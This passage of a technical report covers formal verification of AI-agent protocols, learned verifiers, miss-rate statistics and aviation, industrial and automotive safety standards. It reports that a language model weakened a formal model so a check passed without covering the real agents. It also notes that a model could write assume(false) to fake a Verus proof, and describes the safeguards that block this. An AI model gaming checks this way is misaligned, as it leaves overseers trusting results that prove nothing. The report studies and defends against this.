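4. An SMT solver, which extends SAT solving to arithmetic, searches all possible steps of the system for one that breaks the rules.
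5. If the solver finds such a step, they add it to the training data and train again. If no such step exists, the property is proved.

A year later, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues extended the method to safety in *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*. They added a threshold κ and defined the invariant as the set of states for which the network's output is at most κ. All initial states must be in the invariant, and the ranking rules apply only to steps that start there. Because these steps never increase the output, they cannot leave the invariant.

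The same rules also exclude unsafe states. After a safety violation, the automaton stays in an accepting state forever, so the network's output would have to fall forever, which is impossible. Any network that passes the check must therefore give such states an output above κ.

They also replaced gradual training with a constraint solver that computes the network's parameters directly. The solver starts without any data and learns only from the counterexamples the check returns. It tries a linear function first and adds neurons only if that fails. Linear functions alone were enough for 48% of tasks, and allowing neurons raised this to 87%.

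The table shows how many tasks each program solved within five hours per task. nuXmv is a successor of NuSMV.

| Study and type of property | Tasks | Neural, 2024 | Neural, 2025 | nuXmv | ABC | rIC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, liveness | 194 | 180 | – | 117 | 57 | – |
| 2025, safety | 206 | – | 190 | 206 | 206 | 196 |
| 2025, liveness | 219 | 172 | 192 | 180 | 78 | 110 |
| 2025, safety and liveness combined | 209 | – | 172 | 154 | 96 | 129 |

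A leading commercial tool solved 156 of the 194 tasks in the 2024 study.

The neural method's lead in 2024 depended heavily on the set-up. When the 2025 study reran the same 194 liveness tasks with a newer version of nuXmv and a larger computer, the 2024 neural method and nuXmv solved 172 each. Across all 634 of its tasks, the 2025 study's new neural method solved 554 and nuXmv solved 540.

The 2025 method's main advantage is speed. With seven seconds per liveness task, it solved as many as nuXmv did with five hours. It has no such advantage on pure safety properties, the kind that rule out collisions. nuXmv and ABC solved all the safety tasks, while the neural method left 16 unsolved.

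Training can also be erratic. In the first study, the 2024 method solved all 14 tasks for a display controller and none of the 10 for a video controller. In the second, it solved 3 and 9. Such instability would make a classifier's verdicts unreliable, but here it only changed which tasks received a proof, because an exact check confirms each proof.

### When the check becomes the bottleneck

In the 2024 study, checking the network took most of the computing time. Training took less than a minute on 70% of the tasks. Training was faster than the check on 97% of the tasks, and at least ten times faster on 46%. The solver has to consider the arithmetic of the design and the network together for every possible state, so the networks had to be tiny, with hidden layers of 8 and 5 neurons. Some properties could be proved only with larger networks, but the check was faster with a smaller network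 when one was enough.

In the 2025 study, finding the network was the weaker part. The constraint solver returned no usable result on 13% of tasks because it crashed, made numerical errors or found no solution. Only two tasks ran out of time. A different solver raised the share of completed tasks from 87% to 96% but was about seven times slower.

The method can only prove that a property holds. An unsafe design has no valid certificate, so the program searches without success until it stops, and a team would need to run a separate search for violations alongside it. The benchmarks are textbook circuits, such as counters and display controllers, and do not include systems of interacting agents.

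### Learned choices inside an exact checker

Learning can also speed up an existing checker without producing the proof itself. When IC3 excludes an unreachable state, it can drop some of that state's details to exclude similar states too. Dropping many details excludes more states at once, but the exclusion may no longer hold a few steps later. If IC3 drops only a few, it may have to exclude thousands of similar states one by one.

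*A-IC3* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a contextual bandit to make this decision. A contextual bandit is a simple learning algorithm that tries several options and increasingly chooses those that worked well in similar situations. Here, the bandit picks one of seven settings based on facts such as how many states are waiting to be excluded. It is rewarded for exclusions that are short and remain valid for many steps. It learns while the checker runs, so it needs no training beforehand.

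With one hour per task, this version of rIC3 solved 653 of 914 hardware tasks, compared with 603 for the standard version and 629 for the better of two hand-designed alternatives. A SAT solver still tests every exclusion, so a poor choice by the bandit slows the search but cannot change the verdict.

Letting a learned component simplify the model is riskier, because a wrong simplification could remove the violation. *NeuroAbs* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests each simplification before using it. The language model GPT-4o mini takes a processor design and a property, and replaces calculations that seem irrelevant with a value that can be anything. For example, if the property concerns only addition, the result of a subtraction can be arbitrary.

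An SMT solver then tests whether the new statement allows everything the original allowed. If it does, the simplified design is a sound abstraction of the original. Counterexample-guided refinement restores the original version of any statement whose replacement causes false counterexamples. This took 1.65 rounds and about 7 seconds on average.

The solver accepted 95.3% of the rewritten statements. Without instructions and examples, the acceptance rate rose to 96.5%, but only because the language model mostly copied the original. It averaged about 4 real simplifications, compared with 236 in the full system. The acceptance rate therefore measures how often proposals are valid, but not whether they are useful.

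The simplifications reduced the average proof time of AVR, an older model checker, from 607 to 335 seconds, but that of rIC3 only from 18.7 to 16.9 seconds. These times apparently exclude the language model's work, which took about 5 to 11 minutes in eight examples from the larger designs. For proofs that rIC3 finds in seconds, this preparation would take far more time than it saves. It is more useful for long searches. In six and a half hours, bounded model checking of one processor reached an average depth of 225 steps with the simplifications, compared with 129 without them.

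### Protocols and strategies for several agents

Xia and colleagues applied the same principle to coordination protocols that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for groups of agents. They used TLC, a model checker for TLA+, which is a language for specifying concurrent systems. TLC checked every protocol in less than a minute, and usually in less than a second, although the largest had 7.7 million states.

The language model's first attempt passed on 14 of the 16 easy tasks but only 4 of the 16 hard ones. All nine tasks that used only locks passed on the first attempt, so the difficulties came from messages. Deadlocks accounted for 20 of the 29 failed attempts. In one common pattern, a failed tool call caused an agent to send one extra message, but the coordinating agent stopped after the expected number.

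The repairs also helped when agents carried out the protocols. On 15 tasks, 31.1% of runs with an unverified protocol ended in deadlock or livelock, compared with 14.1% of runs with a verified protocol. In livelock, agents stay active without making progress.

Five other attempts failed because TLC ran out of time. After some of these timeouts, the language model simplified the retries in the formal model, while the real agents still used the full version. The check then passed, but it no longer covered everything the agents could do. A bad proposal is harmless only if the program that makes it cannot change the model or the property being checked.

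Learned strategies can go through a similar check. *Strategy Synthesis and Compression for Multi-Agent Autonomous Systems* (Gu, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) plans the work of up to six autonomous vehicles in a quarry, where wheel loaders fill trucks with stones and the trucks take them to a crusher. Exhaustive search had worked only for fewer than five vehicles.

The tool MoCReL uses reinforcement learning on simulated runs to propose a strategy for the vehicles. The model checker UPPAAL Stratego then explores everything that can happen while they follow it, including variations in how long each task takes. This is easier than exhaustive planning because the strategy rules out most of the vehicles' alternatives. If the check fails, MoCReL collects more runs and learns again.

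In 41 of 50 cases, the checker confirmed that the vehicles always eventually finish the job. In one of the other cases, strategies learned from a few hundred runs reached the goal in simulation with an estimated probability above 97%, but no learned strategy passed the exact check, even after 100,000 training runs.

Keeping only the choices that the checker encountered also shrinks a strategy, in one case from 103 megabytes to 0.05 megabytes. But the strategies cannot refer to clocks, so the method does not handle requirements such as finishing within an hour.

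*Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge* (2026) describes GGMS, a system that searches for protocols that tolerate crashes and lost messages. GGMS checks every possible execution of a protocol, but only for a fixed number of processes.

### Proofs written by language models

Proving safety for any number of processes usually requires an invariant, and experts often spend weeks or months finding one for a distributed protocol. Language models have begun to reduce this time. In *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026) first asked a model for the whole invariant at once. They tested this on two-phase commit, a protocol in which a group of computers makes a change only if all of them vote for it.

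Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 44 of its attempts before running out of time. Each attempt combined 13 to 26 rules, many of them correct. But Claude often included the false rule that the coordinator signals an abort only if some computer has not voted yes. A computer can also vote yes and then crash, which leads to an abort too. The checker rejected the combination without showing which rule was wrong, so Claude kept switching between similar versions.

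Cao and colleagues then built IC3Syn, which uses much smaller proposals. The program searches for bad states as IC3 does, and the language model suggests rules that exclude them. A checker tests each rule separately. For two-phase commit, IC3Syn found an eight-rule invariant in 171 seconds with only two requests to the language model. If the language model never suggests a usable rule, the program excludes the known bad states directly.

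IC3Syn found invariants for all 29 protocols in the test, including an industrial protocol for reconfiguring MongoDB databases, which none of four earlier tools had solved. The program works on small instances, where an invariant might hold only by coincidence. Cao and colleagues therefore used TLAPS, a proof checker for TLA+, to confirm that every invariant also holds for the protocol at any size.

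In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) tested proof writing on a much larger scale. They translated TLA+ specifications into the language of Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Anthropic's Opus then wrote proofs of safety and liveness properties, and Verus checked the proofs.

| Translator | Specification–property pairs | Usable translations | Proof attempts | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
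| Conventional program | 16,459 | 5,160 | 5,160 | 3,094 (60%) |
| Language model | 16,459 | 12,352 | 500 | 492 (98%) |

The 60% probably understates how well Opus writes proofs, since some properties are false or depend on assumptions missing from the specification. The 98% overstates it, because the 500 tasks came from those Opus had already proved in the other translation.

A language model can also write a proof that passes the checker without proving the property. In Verus, `assume(false)` makes any claim provable, because everything follows from a contradiction. Strelbytska and colleagues use scripts to block such statements and any edits to the specification. Only a separate user account can accept a proof, so the language model cannot accept its own. A second session of the model reviews the work, including any claim that a property is false. In one case, the second session rejected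 such a claim, and the first session then proved the property.

These safeguards don't fully cover the translation. When a language model translates the specification, only another language model judges whether the meaning is the same, so Verus could accept a correct proof of the wrong property.

With proofs of this kind, an engineer no longer needs months of expert work for each protocol. A proof that holds for any number of agents also avoids the state-space explosion. More of the remaining work is in writing the right specification and making sure that the real agents follow it. Strelbytska and colleagues leave the link between specification and program to future work.

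### Using a predictor to order the queue

A classifier such as OCTAL, which only predicts "safe" or "unsafe", gives an exact checker no proof to confirm, but it can still determine which cases the checker examines first. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 designs are unsafe. The classifier flags 186 designs, and 84 of those are unsafe.

| Policy | Exact checks | Violations found in the first 186 checks | Unsafe designs accepted |
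|---|---|---|---|
| Check all in random order | 1,000 | about 19 | 0 |
| Check all, flagged designs first | 1,000 | 84 | 0 |
| Check only flagged designs, accept the rest | 186 | 84 | 16 |

Checking the flagged designs first finds the first violation after about 2 checks on average, compared with 10 in random order. Developers can start repairs earlier, and the checker still finds the other 16 violations later, but the total work stays the same. The last policy saves work only because a prediction replaces a proof.

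If time runs out after 186 checks, the team can still avoid missed violations by not using the 814 unchecked designs. The same applies to any design on which the checker runs out of time or memory.

Skipping the slow check is sound if a faster method has already proved the case safe, as in the two-stage method of Hosseini and colleagues. A team can also reject all flagged designs without checking them. In the example, this would discard 102 safe designs but would not miss any more violations.

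The predictive monitor of Cairoli and colleagues, by contrast, skips cases based on a prediction, which is why it still missed some violations.

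## How many missed violations are tolerable

A team that releases systems because a learned verifier predicts they are safe will eventually release an unsafe one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many systems the verifier checks, how many of them are unsafe, and how much harm a missed one causes, so the tolerable miss rate varies between deployments.

### From a yearly limit to a miss rate

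The number of violations that get through follows from a simple product:

`expected misses = cases × base rate × miss rate`

Suppose a company uses a learned verifier to decide which configurations of its agents go live. The verifier judges 10,000 configurations a year, of which 1% are unsafe, and it misses 1% of the unsafe ones. The company releases 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 unsafe configuration a year on average. At OCTAL's 16% miss rate on its harder test set, the company would release 16 a year.

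A company that knows how many unsafe releases it can accept can turn the formula round:

`highest tolerable miss rate = tolerated misses / (cases × base rate)`

| Tolerated unsafe releases | Miss rate needed if 1% of 10,000 are unsafe | If 10% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| one a year | 1% | 0.1% |
| one in 10 years | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| one in 100 years | 0.01% | 0.001% |

Some unsafe releases do no harm. If one in 20 causes an accident before somebody notices the flaw, one unsafe release a year means one accident every 20 years on average. But a company should rely on such a figure only if it has evidence for it, and not at all if attackers are looking for such flaws.

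The base rate is usually the least certain number. The company can estimate it by running an exact checker on a random sample of configurations, but the rate can change later. A better model may write fewer unsafe configurations, and engineers who trust the verifier may check their own work less carefully.

The count of cases has to include every submission, not just every finished configuration. If an agent revises a rejected configuration and resubmits it while it is still unsafe, the verifier has another chance to miss a violation. With a miss rate of 1% and independent errors, the chance that at least one of ten unsafe versions passes is 9.6%.

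### The risk left after a "safe" verdict

Someone about to release a particular system needs a different number, the probability that this system is unsafe even though the verifier cleared it. Bayes' rule gives it. Write b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the share of safe cases that the verifier flags:

`remaining risk = b × m / (b × m + (1 − b) × (1 − f))`

If a verifier with a 2% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate checks a million systems, of which 1% are unsafe, it clears 200 of the 10,000 unsafe systems and 940,500 of the 990,000 safe ones. The unsafe share of the cleared systems is 200 / 940,700, or about 0.02%. A cleared system therefore has about a 1 in 4,700 chance of being unsafe, compared with 1 in 100 before the check.

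The same verifier leaves very different risks when the base rate changes.

| Base rate | Risk after a "safe" verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 47,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 4,700 |
| 10% | 1 in 430 |
| 50% | about 1 in 50 |

An average base rate can therefore mislead. If configurations with two agents are rarely unsafe and those with twenty often are, a "safe" verdict on a large team deserves much less trust than one on a small team. The company should do the calculation separately for each group of configurations.

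False alarms hardly affect the remaining risk. If the verifier flagged half of all safe systems instead of 5%, the risk after a "safe" verdict would rise only from 0.021% to 0.040%. False alarms matter because they waste work. In the example, only about one in six flagged systems is unsafe.

A low remaining risk is also weak evidence that the verifier works well. When unsafe systems are rare, even a program that labels every system "safe" leaves a low risk.

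### When an exact check is worth its price

Suppose an exact check costs $1,000 and an unsafe release costs $10 million. Without the check, the expected loss is the probability that the system is unsafe times $10 million. The check pays for itself if this loss is more than $1,000:

`check if probability of unsafe > cost of check / harm = 1,000 / 10,000,000 = 1 in 10,000`

In the last example, 1 in 4,700 cleared systems has a violation, which is above this threshold. The expected loss is about $2,100 per cleared system, so the company should run the exact check on those systems too, and the learned verifier saves no checks.

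The verifier can save checks only if it brings the remaining risk below 1 in 10,000. With the same base rate and false-alarm rate, this requires a miss rate below about 0.94%. A miss rate of 0.9% would let the company skip roughly 94% of its exact checks, but at 2% the verifier would be useful only for ordering the queue.

The threshold falls as the potential harm grows or exact checks get cheaper, and the miss rate that a careful company should tolerate falls with it. If the harm could reach $10 billion, the threshold falls to 1 in 10 million. Language models can now write many of the proofs that used to take experts months. If this cut the cost of a check from $1,000 to $10, the threshold with the original estimate of harm would fall to 1 in a million, and the verifier would need a miss rate below about 0.01% to justify skipping a check.

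The calculation assumes that the check finishes and that its verdict is conclusive. If the check finishes only half the time and the company releases the unfinished systems anyway, the check averts only half the expected loss, and the threshold doubles to 1 in 5,000. A flaw in the formal model reduces the value of the check in the same way, because the check cannot avert harm that the model leaves out.

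### Comparing with a checker that does not always finish

Learned verifiers can miss violations that an exact checker would catch, but exact checkers often run out of time or memory. A fair comparison has to include what the team does with the systems the exact checker couldn't finish.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 systems, 100 are unsafe. The exact checker fails to finish on 1,500, including 5 of the unsafe ones. The learned verifier again misses 2% of unsafe systems and flags 5% of safe ones.

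| Policy | Unsafe systems released | Safe systems held back |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check, release the unfinished | 5 | 0 |
| Exact check, hold back the unfinished | 0 | 1,495 |
| Learned verifier alone | 2 | 495 |
| Exact check, learned verifier for the unfinished | 0.1 | 75 |

If the team releases systems that the exact checker did not finish checking, the learned verifier misses fewer unsafe systems than the checker whenever its miss rate is below the share of *unsafe* systems left unfinished. Here that share is 5%, so a verifier that misses 2% does better and one that misses 16% does worse. The share of all systems left unfinished, 15%, is the wrong comparison because unfinished systems may well be unsafe less often than the rest, since the checker finds shallow violations quickly.

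If the team holds back every system that the exact checker has not finished checking, the checker misses no violations within its model, and no learned verifier can do better. But this also holds back 1,495 safe systems. Whether that is too many depends on what the systems are for. A company can do without one more version of a shopping assistant, but holding back a repair to a hospital's alarm system could itself lead to deaths.

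The last policy looks best, but it assumes that the learned verifier still misses only 2% of unsafe systems among those the exact checker fails on, which is hard to check. These are the largest and most complicated systems, and the learned verifier may also do worse on them. If it missed 40% of the unsafe ones, two would get through instead of 0.1. That is no better than using the learned verifier alone, although the policy would probably still hold back fewer safe systems.

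Many experiments can't settle this comparison, because their labels come only from cases that an exact checker finished.

### From single actions to whole tasks

A verifier that judges actions one at a time can have an impressive miss rate and still let most dangerous tasks through. If a task contains k unsafe actions and the verifier misses each one independently with probability m, then

`chance of at least one miss = 1 − (1 − m)^k`

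If a verifier misses 1% of unsafe actions and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 9.6% for 10 unsafe actions and 63% for 100. Keeping that chance below 1% for 100 unsafe actions requires a miss rate of about 0.01%. Adding agents raises the number of unsafe actions, since twenty agents that each propose five produce 100.

A verifier's misses are rarely independent. Copies of one language model tend to make the same kind of mistake, and a verifier that fails to recognise that kind will miss it every time. Suppose all 100 unsafe actions in a task are of one kind, and the verifier misses 1% of kinds. Only 1% of such tasks then have any misses, compared with 63% if misses were independent, but in those tasks all 100 unsafe actions get through. The average is one miss per task in both cases.

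Whether independent or correlated errors are worse depends on the harm. If a single miss does all the damage, as when an agent publishes a password, independent errors are worse because they affect more tasks. If each miss adds to the damage, as with unauthorised refunds, correlated errors concentrate it in a few large losses, which may be harder to survive than the same total spread over many tasks.

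Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't ensure that agents get their work done. In *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), one small model completed fewer than 1% of retail tasks both safely and correctly, with or without a verifier. The same study is the source of the 94% figure that Dantas and colleagues review.

### What safety standards demand of a whole system

Engineers in other fields have set numerical limits on dangerous failures for decades. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with different measures for systems that have to act often and systems that rarely do.

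| Level | Acts more than once a year, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour | Acts once a year or less: chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1% to 10% |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% to 1% |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 0.001% to 0.01% |

An emergency shutdown that a plant needs once in ten years belongs in the last column, and a car's brakes belong in the middle one.

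Part 5 of the standard, the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), describes several ways to derive the level from the risk, some with numbers and some with categories of severity. The standard does not assign a level to each product. The machinery standard IEC 62061 uses the same hourly ranges for its three levels, according to *IEC 62061*, a page by the machine-safety equipment maker Pilz.

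For aircraft, the tolerable failure rate depends on how bad the outcome would be. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, an advisory document on the systems of large aeroplanes, allows a catastrophic failure at most about once in a billion flight hours. Catastrophic means two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for failures that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and once in 100,000 hours for those that only reduce safety margins significantly.

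The figure of one in a billion comes from dividing a target for fatal accidents among possible failures. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that regulators attributed about four fatal accidents per 10 million flight hours to aircraft systems and set a goal of fewer than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so they allotted each condition a hundredth of the goal, or one occurrence per billion flight hours.

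### Turning a system target into a miss rate

None of these targets is a miss rate. They limit how often harm occurs per hour of operation, while a miss rate is a share of unsafe cases. A verifier doesn't need to be right 999,999,999 times in a billion to meet the aviation target, and one that misses only 0.1% of violations doesn't automatically qualify for SIL 2. Converting one into the other requires the rate at which unsafe cases arrive and the chance that a missed one does harm:

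`miss rate ≤ target per hour / (cases per hour × base rate × chance that a miss does harm)`

Suppose a team of agents adjusts valves in a chemical plant, and a learned verifier checks each adjustment before it takes effect. The company accepts one toxic gas release per 10 million hours.

1. The agents propose 1,000 adjustments an hour, of which 1 in 100,000 is unsafe. That makes one unsafe adjustment every 100 hours.
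2. A mechanical relief valve prevents the escape in 99% of cases. Without a verifier, gas would therefore escape once in 10,000 hours.
3. The target is 1,000 times stricter, so the verifier may miss at most 1 in 1,000 unsafe adjustments, or 0.1%.

The tolerable miss rate depends as much on the rest of the plant as on the verifier. Without the relief valve, the limit would be 0.001%. It would also be 0.001% if the company kept the valve but adopted the aviation target of one in a billion hours. If the plant has nine other ways for gas to escape and the company divides its original target equally among all ten, the limit falls from 0.1% to 0.01%.

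The hourly measure applies here because the verifier faces an unsafe adjustment about 88 times a year. The chance of failing when needed, in the last column of the SIL table, is closer to a miss rate, but it applies only where the safety function has to act once a year or less.

The hourly limits that Pilz lists are for random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks, which engineers can estimate from the known failure rates of parts. A learned verifier usually makes the same mistake on the same input, so its errors are not random in this sense, and an attacker who finds one can use it again. IEC 61508 deals with design errors mainly by prescribing how to develop and test a system. A team can use the arithmetic of the integrity levels, but it can't claim a level from a measured miss rate alone.

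### Barriers that must not fail alone

Aviation rules also restrict how a system reaches its target. The FAA requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. If two failures together can cause a catastrophe and the first can stay hidden for more than one flight, the probability that the hidden failure is present must be at most 1 in 1,000. While it is present, the remaining failures that would lead to catastrophe may occur at most on the order of once in 100,000 hours.

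One of the FAA's worked examples shows that a low combined probability isn't enough. The hidden failure has a probability of 4 in 1,000 and the other failure a probability of 1 in 4 million per flight, so the probability of both is 1 in a billion. The design still breaks the rule because the hidden failure's probability can't exceed 1 in 1,000, however unlikely the other failure is.

These aircraft rules fit verifiers quite well, because a blind spot in a learned verifier is a hidden failure that nobody notices until an unsafe case arrives. By the same standard, a verifier that guards against a catastrophe would need a miss rate of at most 0.1%, even if the agents it checks almost never proposed anything unsafe. If the agents routinely propose unsafe actions, a single miss is enough for a catastrophe, so the verifier can't be the only barrier, whatever its miss rate.

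Adding a second learned verifier may not help, because two verifiers trained on the same data or running on the same language model probably miss the same kinds of violations. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent. An exact check or a mechanical limit is a more convincing second barrier because it fails for different reasons.

### Rules for tools that may fail to detect an error

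Some industries have rules for the tools that engineers use before release, and a verifier used this way is one of those tools. In aviation, the software standard DO-178C classifies tools by the effects their errors could have, and a companion standard, DO-330, lists the requirements for qualifying each kind. Both are also official in Europe under other names. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts them as one way, but not the only way, to show that software complies with the regulations.

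DO-178C has three criteria:

- **Criterion 1** covers tools that could put an error into the software, such as a program that writes code.
- **Criterion 2** covers tools that could only fail to detect an error, but whose results the team also uses as a reason to drop other checks or development steps.
- **Criterion 3** covers tools that could only fail to detect an error and that replace nothing beyond the check they perform.

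Suppose a learned verifier judges whether a coordination protocol can deadlock. Criterion 3 applies if the team only claims that it has checked for deadlock, but criterion 2 applies if the team also cancels some of its tests because the verifier approved the protocol. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that criterion 2 is stricter because several successive checks should catch errors. A tool that justifies removing one of these checks has to be more trustworthy.

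The levels run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A criterion 3 tool always needs only TQL-5. A criterion 2 tool needs TQL-4 if it checks the two most critical classes of software, and TQL-5 otherwise. TQL-5 has 14 objectives, compared with 76 for TQL-1, and requires no evidence about the tool's development (Forum for Aeronautical Software, *Tool Qualification Impacts*, 2020). At TQL-4, according to Pothon, the developer must describe everything the tool does and verify that it does so.

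Neither level sets a maximum miss rate. The user specifies what the tool must do and shows that it does so in the environment where it will run. This suits a program that either follows its specification or has a bug, but it suits a classifier badly because every known miss contradicts a requirement such as "report every protocol that can deadlock". A team could write a weaker requirement, such as "report at least 99.9% of them", but would then have to persuade the authority that such a tool can replace a check. According to Pothon, the committee's general aim is that a tool should be at least as dependable as the manual work it replaces. That would be a reasonable test for a learned verifier too, but someone would have to measure how many violations human reviewers miss.

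The rules do not require a learned verifier to be qualified if a team verifies its output independently or does not use it to show compliance. A classifier that only decides the order in which an exact checker examines systems needs no qualification, and neither does a language model that proposes invariants for an exact checker to test. In both cases, the exact checker needs to be qualified instead.

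Even exact checkers need to be shown to be trustworthy. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, studied the obstacles to qualifying model checkers. They proposed, among other things, having the model checker write a proof certificate and qualifying only the small program that checks it. Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues, in *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, produced a qualification package for the model checker Kind 2 and also showed that a separate checker could verify its certificates. Checking certificates would work just as well if a neural network had written the proof.

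The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 leads to a similar result with two questions. The first is whether the tool could introduce errors or fail to detect them, which Siemens describes as tool impact. The impact is TI1 if there is an argument that the tool can do neither, and TI2 otherwise. The second is how likely the team is to prevent or detect the tool's mistake, rated from TD1 for high confidence to TD3 for anything below medium. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* explains how the two ratings combine into a tool confidence level, and only the lowest level, TCL1, requires no qualification.

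| Use of a learned verifier | Impact | Detection | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact check follows on every case | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1, no qualification |
| Reviewers examine some of the cleared cases | TI2 | probably TD2 | TCL2, qualification |
| Nothing follows a "safe" verdict | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3, qualification |

If the exact check covers only flagged cases, the team stays in the last row, because nobody would detect a missed violation. Under the standards for both aircraft and cars, the main question is what would catch the tool's mistakes, not how rare they are.

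### Objections to a fixed number when harm is irreversible

Calculated probabilities can be badly wrong, and it isn't acceptable to wait for a catastrophe to reveal the error. The FAA generally considers a calculation alone insufficient to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, because the analysis is itself variable and uncertain. If experience indicates that a failure can happen, a calculated probability of one in a billion doesn't make the design acceptable. The FAA still uses the number, but combines it with engineering judgment and the rule about single failures. It has left the values unchanged since the 1970s because aircraft designed under the combined rules have had an acceptable safety record. That record supports the combination, but doesn't show that the number would be enough alone.

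Another objection is that averages make sense only for losses one can recover from. A company that loses $10 million can compensate its customers, repair the fault and continue, but it can't make up for a death or the permanent loss of critical data. A risk of 1% a year amounts to 26% over 30 years. This is a good reason to reject a yearly limit that ignores how long the system will run, but a limit on the total risk avoids the problem. To keep the total below 1% over 30 years, the yearly risk has to be about 0.03%.

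The same problem arises across companies. If 1,000 companies each accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster each year, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 10% a year. That may be far more than the public would accept, even if every company stays within its own limit. Somebody has to set the total risk first and then divide it among the companies, as the regulators divided theirs among 100 failure conditions. This would be harder for AI agents, because nobody knows how many companies will run them, and one flaw in a widely used model could affect many companies at once.

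Some people would refuse to put a finite number on irreversible harm. In the cost formula, an unlimited harm lowers the threshold to zero, so no system may go live until an exact check of it has finished. That policy is coherent and may be right for a few kinds of action. It still leaves some risk, because the formal model can be wrong and the agents can depart from it. Holding systems back can also do irreversible harm, as with the delayed repair to the hospital's alarm system. A team that refuses to state a number still accepts some risk whenever it releases a system, and it can't tell whether that risk is too high.

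A numerical limit can also discourage improvement, because a team allowed one miss in 1,000 has little reason to aim for one in 10,000, even if the improvement would be easy. The FAA says its numerical values are not goals for accident rates, and the regulation requires manufacturers to eliminate dangerous hidden failures as far as practical. A similar rule for verifiers would require a team to fix every blind spot it knows of, even if the verifier's miss rate is already below the limit.

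These replies support using the number as a ceiling to rule out verifiers. They give much less support to the claim that a verifier below the ceiling is safe enough, especially when the ceiling is so low that FAA-style judgment has to fill in for missing data. Where a single miss could do irreversible harm, requiring a proof or an independent second barrier is easier to justify than relying on a very small miss rate.

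## How a verifier's miss rate can be established

A team can show that a verifier's miss rate is below a limit by giving it cases known to be unsafe and counting how many it misses. A few thousand such cases can support a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, while 1 in a million takes a few million. Either result applies only to cases like the ones in the test.

### No misses in n unsafe cases

Suppose a verifier misses a share p of unsafe cases, and a team tests it on n of them, chosen independently. It catches all n with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

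`(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n`

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report no complications. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without cutting a bile duct can rule out a risk above 1%, but not a risk of 0.5%.

Each miss raises the bound, so the team needs more cases to support the same limit.

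| Misses in the test | 95% upper bound | Unsafe cases needed for 1 in 1,000 | For 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 3,000 | 3 million |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 4,700 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 6,300 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 10,500 | 10.5 million |

A verifier whose miss rate is below the limit can still fail a test with few cases. If the limit is 0.1% and the test has 3,000 unsafe cases, a verifier that misses 0.05% of such cases has only a 22% chance of missing none, and one that misses 0.01% has a 74% chance.

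Only unsafe cases count towards n. If 1% of cases are unsafe, the team has to label about 300,000 random cases to find 3,000 unsafe ones. That costs $300 million at $1,000 per exact check, or $3 million at $10. In the chemical plant that needed a miss rate of 0.1%, the agents propose one unsafe valve adjustment every 100 hours, so collecting 3,000 would take 34 years.

Constructing unsafe cases is faster. Phan and colleagues did this by running their systems backwards from unsafe states. Their main network missed none of the 5,000 unsafe states in a set of 10,000 cruise-control states. By the rule of three, its miss rate on states constructed this way is below 3/5,000, or 0.06%, with 95% confidence.

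### An exact interval for one error in 56

The rule of three covers only clean results. For other results, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact interval. Two of the classifiers that Zhu and colleagues trained to predict NuSMV's verdicts made one error in 56 test records, an error rate of 1.8%. The upper end of the 95% interval is the error rate at which one error or none would happen only 2.5% of the time:

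`(1 − p)^56 + 56 × p × (1 − p)^55 = 0.025, so p = 9.6%`

The lower end is the rate at which one error or more would happen only 2.5% of the time:

`1 − (1 − p)^56 = 0.025, so p = 0.045%`

At 95% confidence, the reported accuracy of 98.2% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy from 90.4% to 99.95%. A team that wants only an upper bound on the error rate can use a one-sided 95% bound, which is 8.2%.

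The usual textbook formula, which approximates the errors by a bell curve, gives an interval from −1.7% to 5.3%. If the verifier makes no errors in the test, the formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, which would mean that the verifier is certainly perfect. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that this formula is erratic and that the common textbook rules for when to trust it are misleading. The Clopper–Pearson interval is often wider than necessary, but here an interval that is too wide is safer than one that is too narrow.

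The miss rate is even less certain than the error rate, because only about 36 of the 56 records should be violations. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 12.5% if the single error was a missed violation, and 8% if it was a false alarm.

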